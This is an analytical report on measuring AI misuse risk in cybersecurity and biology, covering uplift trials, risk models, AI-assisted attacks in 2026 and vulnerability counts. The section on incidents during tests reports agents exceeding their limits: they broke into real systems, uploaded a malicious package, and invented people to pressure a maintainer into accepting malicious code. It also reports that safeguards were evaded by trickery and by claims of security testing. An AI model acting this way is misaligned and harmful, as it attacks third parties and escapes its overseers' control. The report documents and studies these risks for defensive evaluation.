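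This delay is partly inherent in testing, because testers can't measure an ability until some version of a model has it. They can shorten the delay by testing early versions during training. Anthropic first saw signs during training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, and these were enough to justify a review before staff used it widely. Companies can instead act on a forecast, as OpenAI did with its warnings in November and December 2025. Those warnings were the clearest case of a company preparing the public for a threshold before announcing a model that might cross it.

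OpenAI also gave less notice as the danger grew between February and September 2026. The public had at least eight weeks' warning of the first High rating in cybersecurity, but less than four weeks' warning of the first Critical one. Two cases are too few to establish a trend. OpenAI may have needed less time in September because it already had safeguards to build on, but a company or hospital that must repair its own systems doesn't have that advantage.

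Precautions taken under uncertainty can hinder legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow down or block some of it, including work by defenders. A developer that treats every uncertain result as dangerous will put similar limits on many harmless models. That still seems reasonable when missing one dangerous model could cause severe harm, but it becomes harder to defend if nobody later checks whether the precautions were necessary. GPT-5.3-Codex's rating, for example, looked premature for a month and then well timed.

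These cases also can't show how often tests miss a dangerous model, because in all four a company raised the alarm. If a developer had wrongly judged a model safe, it would have announced nothing and added no new safeguards, and the model wouldn't be among the four. To find such misses, researchers would have to retest older models with better methods or look for harm that attackers caused with models below the thresholds.

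## From test scores to harm: trials with people and risk estimates

When OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their biology safeguards in 2025, neither knew whether its model could guide a novice through real laboratory work. A benchmark can't settle that because it tests the model's answers, not what a person can do with them. The person may ask the wrong question, miss a mistake, or lack the manual skill to follow good advice. Uplift trials measure people's performance by giving one group the model and another group only the tools they would otherwise have, then comparing how well the two groups do.

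### What a trial needs

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers specify the AI system, the outcome, the participants and the alternative to AI, instead of using the loose label "human uplift study". Changing any of these can alter the result. For example, a model that helps beginners a lot may help professionals only a little.

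Researchers also need to decide at random who gets the model. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a hacking contest in which 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. Nobody assigned the teams to use AI, so some of the gap may come from other differences between the two groups.

Random assignment doesn't stop people in the comparison group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants can use a chatbot at home. A bonus for good results gives them a reason to do so. If people in the comparison group secretly get help from AI, the trial will probably understate the uplift.

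Laboratory trials are slow and expensive. The largest published one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had 153 participants, who attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or more than 22,000 hours in total. That was still too few participants to detect a moderate effect.

### Hacking with a chatbot and with an agent

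AISI commissioned the research institute RAND to run a trial on hacking. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people, including novices and people with technical skills, between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. The challenges formed three attack chains, covering networks, operating systems and software flaws.

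AI mostly had no statistically significant effect on whether participants completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Novices who solved a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this result wasn't significant either. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so an effect on completion would have been hard to detect there.

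AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave the novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured what people could do with models that sometimes refused. An attacker using an open-weight model without safeguards might have gained more.

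In June, a month after publishing these results, RAND reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) that an AI agent could solve the same challenges. The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the trial had struggled with the harder ones for up to eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck. They concluded that attacks that had been beyond both novices and fairly technical users of 2025 chatbots were now within reach of anyone who could install Claude Code.

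That conclusion is plausible, but the follow-up involved no novices, so it wasn't another uplift trial. Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from each. One model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money.

RAND's main caveat is that AI may also be helping defenders, which tests of offence alone don't measure. The targets in the challenges were passive, like those in AISI's early ranges. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, though these cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

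### The first biology trials

OpenAI's trial in January 2024 included 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Some used the internet and a research version of GPT-4 that was less likely to refuse, and the others used only the internet. Judges gave a score out of 10 to their written answers to questions about biological threats. Access to the model raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The trial didn't test whether anyone could carry out what they had written.

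*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that tested practical work at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to carry out a common, harmless procedure. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three with only the internet had finished.

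Even if the model made no difference, a first-attempt result at least that favourable to it would occur about 26% of the time. An expert also helped people who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such trials should mainly record where and how a model helps, because people vary too much for small groups to give statistically reliable results. In early test runs, for example, a version of ChatGPT with video and audio often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

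AISI reported stronger effects in 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, models made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus than the internet alone did. AISI also found that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first result measures uplift in planning, but the second doesn't measure uplift unless it comes with a success rate for similar people without a model.

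### Written tests and laboratory work compared

Two trials published in February 2026 allow a better comparison, because both gave novices access to leading models from around mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. One used written and computer-based tests, and the other took place in a laboratory.

On the tests, the models helped novices a great deal. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. Average accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. The paper describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. The 95% interval for the odds ratio was 2.63 to 6.87, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

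On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. The comparison with experts is less reliable, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. Only ten people answered most of the written questions, each alternating between working with and without AI. AI gave no advantage on one long task, perhaps because the researchers had already given everyone the key scientific paper and no one needed help finding it.

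Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial for the research group Active Site in the summer of 2025. Participants had eight weeks to learn five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. They used harmless materials. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that the trial couldn't show much about moderate effects. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

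Other measures suggested that AI helped a little. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and they succeeded at growing cells 68.8% of the time, compared with 55.3% for people without it. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site interprets the results as some reassurance that the effect wasn't large.

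Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results aren't independent, because someone who fails an early step can't complete the later ones, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. But they match RAND's finding that AI helped most at the beginning of a hacking chain. If that pattern is real, the number of steps people complete could be a leading indicator, as the average number of steps is on AISI's ranges.

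High scores on the written tests therefore came with large uplift on those tests but no measurable uplift in completing the core laboratory work. A developer who saw only the written results would probably have expected much more uplift in the laboratory trial, as most forecasters did.

### Why the help didn't carry over

Novices may not know how to get the best from a model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. Researchers write test questions in precise technical language that novices may not know how to use, and novices are also less likely to notice a wrong answer.

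A lack of hands-on skill may be another barrier. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show people how to do something. People with AI also rated it less useful in the eighth week than in the second. Those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more practice with the chatbot might not have been enough.

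A later study, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, SecureBio and RAND, November 2026), examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks, and its analysis points to the models themselves. One task began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. In the original data, 56 people appeared to have got this step right, but only 12 of them went on to succeed in the laboratory, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

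The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a workable plan in their final attempt. Of these, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the 21% rate based on the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed at the practical stage even with a good plan. But they found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. If poor advice caused much of the failure in 2025, a new trial could find more uplift even if novices are no more skilled.

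Newer tests are designed to resemble real laboratory work more closely. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records from 20 points in real research projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because images chosen for scientific papers leave out much of the ambiguity of everyday work. These tests may predict practical usefulness better than exam questions do, but they still measure the agent, not a person using it.

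### Turning scores into estimates of risk

Even a perfect uplift trial would not measure risk, because harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack, how often they try and how much damage each success does. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to estimate all of these from test scores. For each of nine kinds of cyberattack, they calculate

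expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, with a 1% chance of success and $1 million in damage per success. They would cause an average of $10 million in damage a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20%, the damage would roughly double, to about $21 million (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). A trial that measured only the chance of success would show a 20% increase and miss most of the added risk.

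The measured inputs are models' scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, which uses real software flaws for which companies have paid rewards. Murray and colleagues estimate the level of risk without AI by combining data on past attacks with expert review. They use expert judgement to link test scores to each factor. For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts estimated what would happen if AI could do benchmark tasks of a given difficulty, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Each expert also gave a range of uncertainty. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew random values from those ranges many times, calculated the damage each time and pooled the results.

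To cover more kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues asked language models to play the experts. The models' probability estimates were similar to the human experts', but the models often predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. Their estimates were also less uncertain, which doesn't mean they were more accurate. One human expert checked the models' estimates for implausible values.

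The results suggest that the best AI of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and that AI able to do every task in the two benchmarks would increase it significantly further. But Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The human experts differed far more about quantities than about probabilities. Their disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models.

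Multiplying the factors also compounds the uncertainty. Suppose each of the four has a 90% range from half to double its central estimate. Even if the errors are independent, the range for total damage runs from about a quarter of the central estimate to four times it (assuming each factor follows a lognormal distribution, the usual choice for multiplied quantities). If the same experts are too optimistic about every factor, the range should be wider still.

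Saturation also limits the method. Claude Opus 4.5 had already scored 82% on Cybench by the end of 2025, so a risk estimate tied to that test has little room to rise as models improve. Murray and colleagues would need harder tests and new judgements about what scores on them mean.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible way to combine evidence. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it, so new evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. The paper's example is phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing passwords or installing malware. It considers how AI affects the realism, personalisation and number of messages, and also the defences against them. Including defences addresses part of RAND's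 objection to tests that cover only offence.

The same kind of calculation shows how much to learn from a trial with no significant result. Suppose someone initially thought it equally likely that AI doubled a novice's odds of completing the core laboratory tasks or made no difference. The Active Site trial had a 64% chance of producing no significant result if AI doubled the odds, and about a 95% chance if it made no difference. After the null result, the probability of a doubling falls only from 50% to 40% (0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40).

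In a full network, benchmarks, experts' attempts to misuse a model and data on real attacks can inform some of the probabilities. People have to judge the rest and decide which variables belong in the diagram. Jackson and colleagues offer a method but don't propose a definitive threshold, so there is no final risk figure whose uncertainty can be compared with Murray and colleagues' results. The uncertainty of such a figure would depend on the least certain estimates, probably including how many criminals adopt a new tool, since the experts in the earlier study disagreed most about quantities of that kind.

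Linking biology trials to harm also relies on judgement, because no trial can test that link directly. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial showed a fivefold uplift.

Both risk models are more useful for showing where people disagree than for deciding whether an AI model is safe to release. If two experts agree about an AI model's benchmark score but disagree about how many attackers would use the model, research on criminals might settle the disagreement, but running the benchmark again won't.

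### Results that describe older models

By the time a trial's results appear, developers have often released better models. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results the following February, nearly two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. RAND published the results of its hacking trial at least eight months after the trial began. If hacking time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, they more than triple in eight months. Models can also change during a trial. Participants in the Active Site trial received GPT-5 partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end.

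The delay makes reassuring results the hardest to use. If an old model gives dangerous help in a trial, its successors probably do too, but if it doesn't, they still might. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

Trials can still help calibrate benchmarks by showing what a given score means in practice. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and novices with o3 and similar models completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than people without them. A developer therefore shouldn't treat a score of 44% on that test as proof of a large practical uplift. But one trial can't show how uplift changes as scores rise. Researchers would need at least one more, with a better model and comparable tasks, to begin estimating that.

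Researchers can also reuse the material from an old trial. Rodriguez and colleagues searched the Active Site conversations for mistakes that newer models no longer make, and RAND gave its old challenges to an agent. Such checks are much cheaper than new trials and can give a rough idea of what has changed. For example, 60 people in the Active Site trial's AI group got far enough to request materials for the task with the planning step. If better advice had given all of them a workable plan, and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well in 2025 may also have been better at the practical work. Only a new trial could test it.

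Calibration is less reliable when people start using AI in a different way. RAND's trial measured how much a chatbot helped people who did the hacking themselves, and its results did not predict well what an agent could do for them. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work on their own, which the 2025 laboratory trial didn't test. People still have to do most of the physical work, so old results may remain informative for longer in biology than in hacking, though GovAI expects that laboratories may eventually automate that work too.

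Active Site argues for continuing measurement in the laboratory. If researchers kept a laboratory, tasks and ethical approval ready, they could start as soon as a developer gave them a new model. But a trial like Active Site's would still take eight weeks, about twice the 27 days between OpenAI's first public warning about Astra and the model's release.

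## What happened outside the tests: attacks, vulnerability counts and incidents

If hacking scores give early warning, serious misuse should come after the scores rise. But the best-known early case came before models had passed the most relevant tests. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, to run much of the operation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic, 2026) reports that the attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Besides writing code, the agent ran commands, moved through the victims' networks and decided what data to collect.

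Tests at the time suggested that AI models still couldn't carry out whole attacks. No model completed AISI's cyber range The Last Ones until April 2026. GPT-5.2-Codex, which came out after Anthropic's disclosure, finished none of Irregular's scenarios, and OpenAI didn't treat any model as High in cybersecurity until February. AISI was still underestimating how fast models' hacking ability was growing.

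The attackers had advantages that a model in a test doesn't have. They built their own scaffold around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary hacking tools. They could also try many targets and needed only some of the attempts to work. For example, a hypothetical agent that can break into 5% of the networks it tries would have a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts on a test range of similar difficulty. An attacker using it against 30 targets would have a 79% chance of getting into at least one.

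The high scores on isolated skills therefore gave better warning of this campaign than the scores of zero on complete attacks. Anyone who waited for a model to finish The Last Ones before issuing a warning would have issued it five months after Anthropic disclosed a real case.

### What Anthropic's banned accounts show

One campaign could be an exception, so Guru and colleagues also analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

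Most of these banned users wanted help preparing an attack. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware, and only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The users in this smaller group had the highest average risk scores. Over the year, requests shifted slightly from building tools to working inside networks. Models in tests progressed in a similar order, performing isolated skills before they could carry out complete attacks.

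The risk scores measure how worrying an account's activity was, not how much damage it did. Guru and colleagues add the points instead of multiplying them so that an account can score highly even if the researchers can't identify a victim. They chose these 832 accounts because Anthropic had enough detail to classify what the users did, so the sample may favour more elaborate operations.

They accept that better detection may explain part of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. For detection alone to raise the share of serious accounts from 33% to 56%, Anthropic would have had to catch about 2.6 times as many of them (85 instead of 33 for every 67 minor ones) without getting any better at detecting minor misuse.

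Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer doesn't appear in any company's records, and a banned user can switch to another model. Victims see the intrusion but usually not the software behind it. A very fast attack may suggest an AI agent, but ordinary automated tools are fast too. Investigators will report more AI-assisted attacks once they know what to look for, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

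### The attacks of autumn 2026

Evidence from victims became much stronger in the autumn of 2026, after a Chinese engineer published Artex, a free program that lets almost any language model run a hacking operation. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and states were using it. In some cases, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The developer removed the program in October, but copies kept spreading.

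According to the FBI's alert, which Salina Post reprinted as *FBI warning* (2026), attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another attack, on customers of an online backup service, led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts.

The European Commission detected a cyberattack on 22 October. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that it disrupted payroll, medical reimbursements and other staff services for more than ten days, though investigators found no broad breach of staff data. The Commission confirmed that the attackers had used AI but didn't name the tool, which press reports identified as Artex. It was the first time the EU had reported such an attack, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official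 Confirms* (2026).

Official statements about the number of attacks changed within weeks. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates by late September, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. British officials were still saying much the same on 3 November. Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

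Both statements could be true, because the number of AI-assisted attacks can rise while the total stays the same if attackers replace their old tools with AI. The NCSC reported the rise more than two months after it began, so a lack of reported attacks in any one month is weak evidence that none happened.

The most advanced models seem to have played a limited part in these attacks. Where the FBI could identify the model attackers had connected to Artex, it was most often one of DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models, which showed no obvious safeguards when users described their work as security testing. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker could already get. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. Record scores for building browser exploits would not have been a good predictor of these attacks, because the attackers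 didn't need that ability.

RAND gave a much better warning in June, when it concluded that coding agents had put such attacks within reach of novices. The FBI dates the first Artex campaigns to August at the latest, about two months after RAND's warning, and also says the program lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations.

Tests had also found that the agents were weak at avoiding detection. The NCSC found that the new attack tools set off many alerts and are easy to detect, though it warned that future tools might be stealthier. Defenders still have to respond quickly enough. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "Super Intelligence" for what others call AI, recommends that organisations automate their first response. It describes Artex as an example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks.

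### A surge in known software flaws

Defenders' records changed before attackers' behaviour did. Epoch AI used public records to count the flaws rated high or critical at 21 organisations. After Mythos Preview reached selected defenders in April 2026, the count was 142% above the 2025 baseline that month and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the figures to rise further, because flaws often enter the public record some time after they are discovered.

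Spending on the search for flaws rose at the same time. Anthropic's programme for defenders included up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI had a programme of its own. If organisations tripled their spending and the new model found 20% more flaws for the same money, the count would be 3.6 times the baseline (3 × 1.2). It would be the same if they raised spending by 20% and the model found three times as many flaws for the same money, so the count alone doesn't show which happened. A comparison with equally funded organisations that had only older models would help, but Epoch AI's sample consists of organisations that used Mythos Preview.

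Reports from the companies are impressive but don't settle this either. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but its claim covered OpenAI's models too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. A startup called AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. But recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large program.

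Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggest a smaller improvement. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than the AI tools the project had used before.

Curl may have had few flaws left to find, because experts have checked it more thoroughly than almost any other program and several AI tools had already searched it. The result therefore doesn't show that the model was bad at finding flaws. Epoch AI takes it as a sign that earlier models were already very good at this. If so, part of the ability that alarmed people in April had arrived earlier, and it was difficult to say when because no test for finding flaws was hard enough.

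The counts are also a poor measure of harm. Repairing a flaw protects anyone who installs the repair, but publishing the repair can also show attackers where the flaw was, which puts everyone else at greater risk. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that even state-backed hackers often use flaws that their victims could have repaired. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month that autumn. Organisations that are slow to install updates may therefore be in more danger than before, even though the software is getting safer.

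### When the tests caused the attacks

Some of the most direct evidence that models can attack real systems came from accidents during tests. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. In most cases they used basic methods, such as exposed login details.

OpenAI's agents were taking the ExploitGym test when they compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI used the two-week pause in some of its training to isolate its training systems more strictly and expand its monitoring. It later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. But testers often switch such safeguards off to see what a model can do, so the safeguards may not prevent similar incidents during tests.

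Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real.

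AISI had a similar incident with models from both companies. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one hacking exercise, in which testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

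Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures don't give a reliable rate for either model, because most of the actions belonged to one connected series and some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible to solve legitimately. But agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

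The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July. Within an hour of the alert, AISI ended all runs of the exercise. It also stopped related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models. It then set out to limit agents' internet access more precisely, monitor tests as they run and check that each task has a legitimate solution. On 1 October AISI published an update on the new security measures and the work that remained. It had resumed high-risk hacking tests by 10 November, when it began testing GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's safeguards off.

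OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during those months, and AISI didn't publish its main hacking results for that model until 1 December. The interruption may be part of the reason, which would mean that an accident in one test can delay the warning from the next.

In these incidents, agents attacked real systems without anyone asking them to, which answers a common doubt about whether success in simulated hacking tests means anything outside them. But the incidents don't show that models can defeat strong defences, because most of the break-ins were simple and AISI's agents failed in their most serious attempts.

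A capability test can't give advance warning of this kind of accident if the harm happens during the test. Small trials beforehand might not help much either. If an agent misbehaves in 3% of runs, 20 trial runs would show no sign of it more than half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). Testers can reduce the danger by restricting internet access, but AISI had allowed access because a human attacker would have it. A safer test may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with the model.

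OpenAI also tested whether its next model, Astra, would repeat the behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, while Astra never did. But on 28 September AISI reported that in its own simulations, Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Passing a test based on one incident is therefore weak evidence that a model won't cause a different one.

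### Why there was no catastrophe

By early December 2026, none of these attacks had come close to what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the spring, sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5's release had not led to disaster. GPT-5.5 was much worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits, but by September OpenAI had released Astra, which it rated Critical, and there was still no catastrophe.

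One explanation is that the warnings overstated the danger. Few people may want to cause damage on that scale, and those who do may lack money, organisation or a way to profit from it. Real networks also have defenders, whom most tests leave out. The autumn attacks partly support this view, since they relied on old weaknesses and were easy to detect.

The other explanation is that precautions worked. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who had months to repair their software before a comparable model was free to download. Ordinary users also couldn't easily use the full hacking ability of OpenAI's models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 1.5% of requests for advanced hacking work, while a version for vetted defenders answered 95%.

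Attempts to trick Sol often got past those safeguards in OpenAI's tests, although monitoring and account bans could stop some of them in practice. The NCSC found that some attackers were buying access to models from illegal resellers, and Greig reports that Amazon caught others stealing access. The popularity of DeepSeek's models may mean that safeguards drove attackers away from American models, but DeepSeek's low prices would have attracted them anyway.

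A few months without a catastrophe are only weak evidence about which explanation is right. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% a year if the warnings are correct and 1% if they are exaggerated. Someone who gave each possibility a 50% chance in April should still give the warnings a 48% chance of being correct after eight months without a catastrophe. If precautions lowered the 10%, those months would be even weaker evidence.

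Researchers could separate the explanations better by giving older and cheaper models the same budget as Mythos Preview and testing whether they can find and exploit the flaws that defenders have repaired since April. If those models can, attackers already had much of the ability and something else must have held them back. If only the restricted models can, limiting access probably mattered. AI companies could also publish how often skilled attackers tried to use their best models and what stopped them.

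Researchers could judge the effect of repairs by comparing organisations that installed them quickly with similar ones that didn't. If the danger is real and the repairs work, the slow organisations should suffer serious attacks through the flaws those repairs fix far more often. If such attacks are rare in both groups, the warnings were probably too strong, at least about what attackers would do.

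Officials disagree about what to expect. The NCSC's annual report says defenders will keep a structural advantage because they control their own systems and can change them. Martin reports that one of the agency's senior officials expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because organisations can't yet trust automated defences to act freely.

A better test of the two explanations began in November, when anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Limits on access could no longer explain the absence of attacks at that level of ability. But the NCSC took more than two months to report the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks, so the effect of Kimi K3.1 Pro may not be visible until early 2027.
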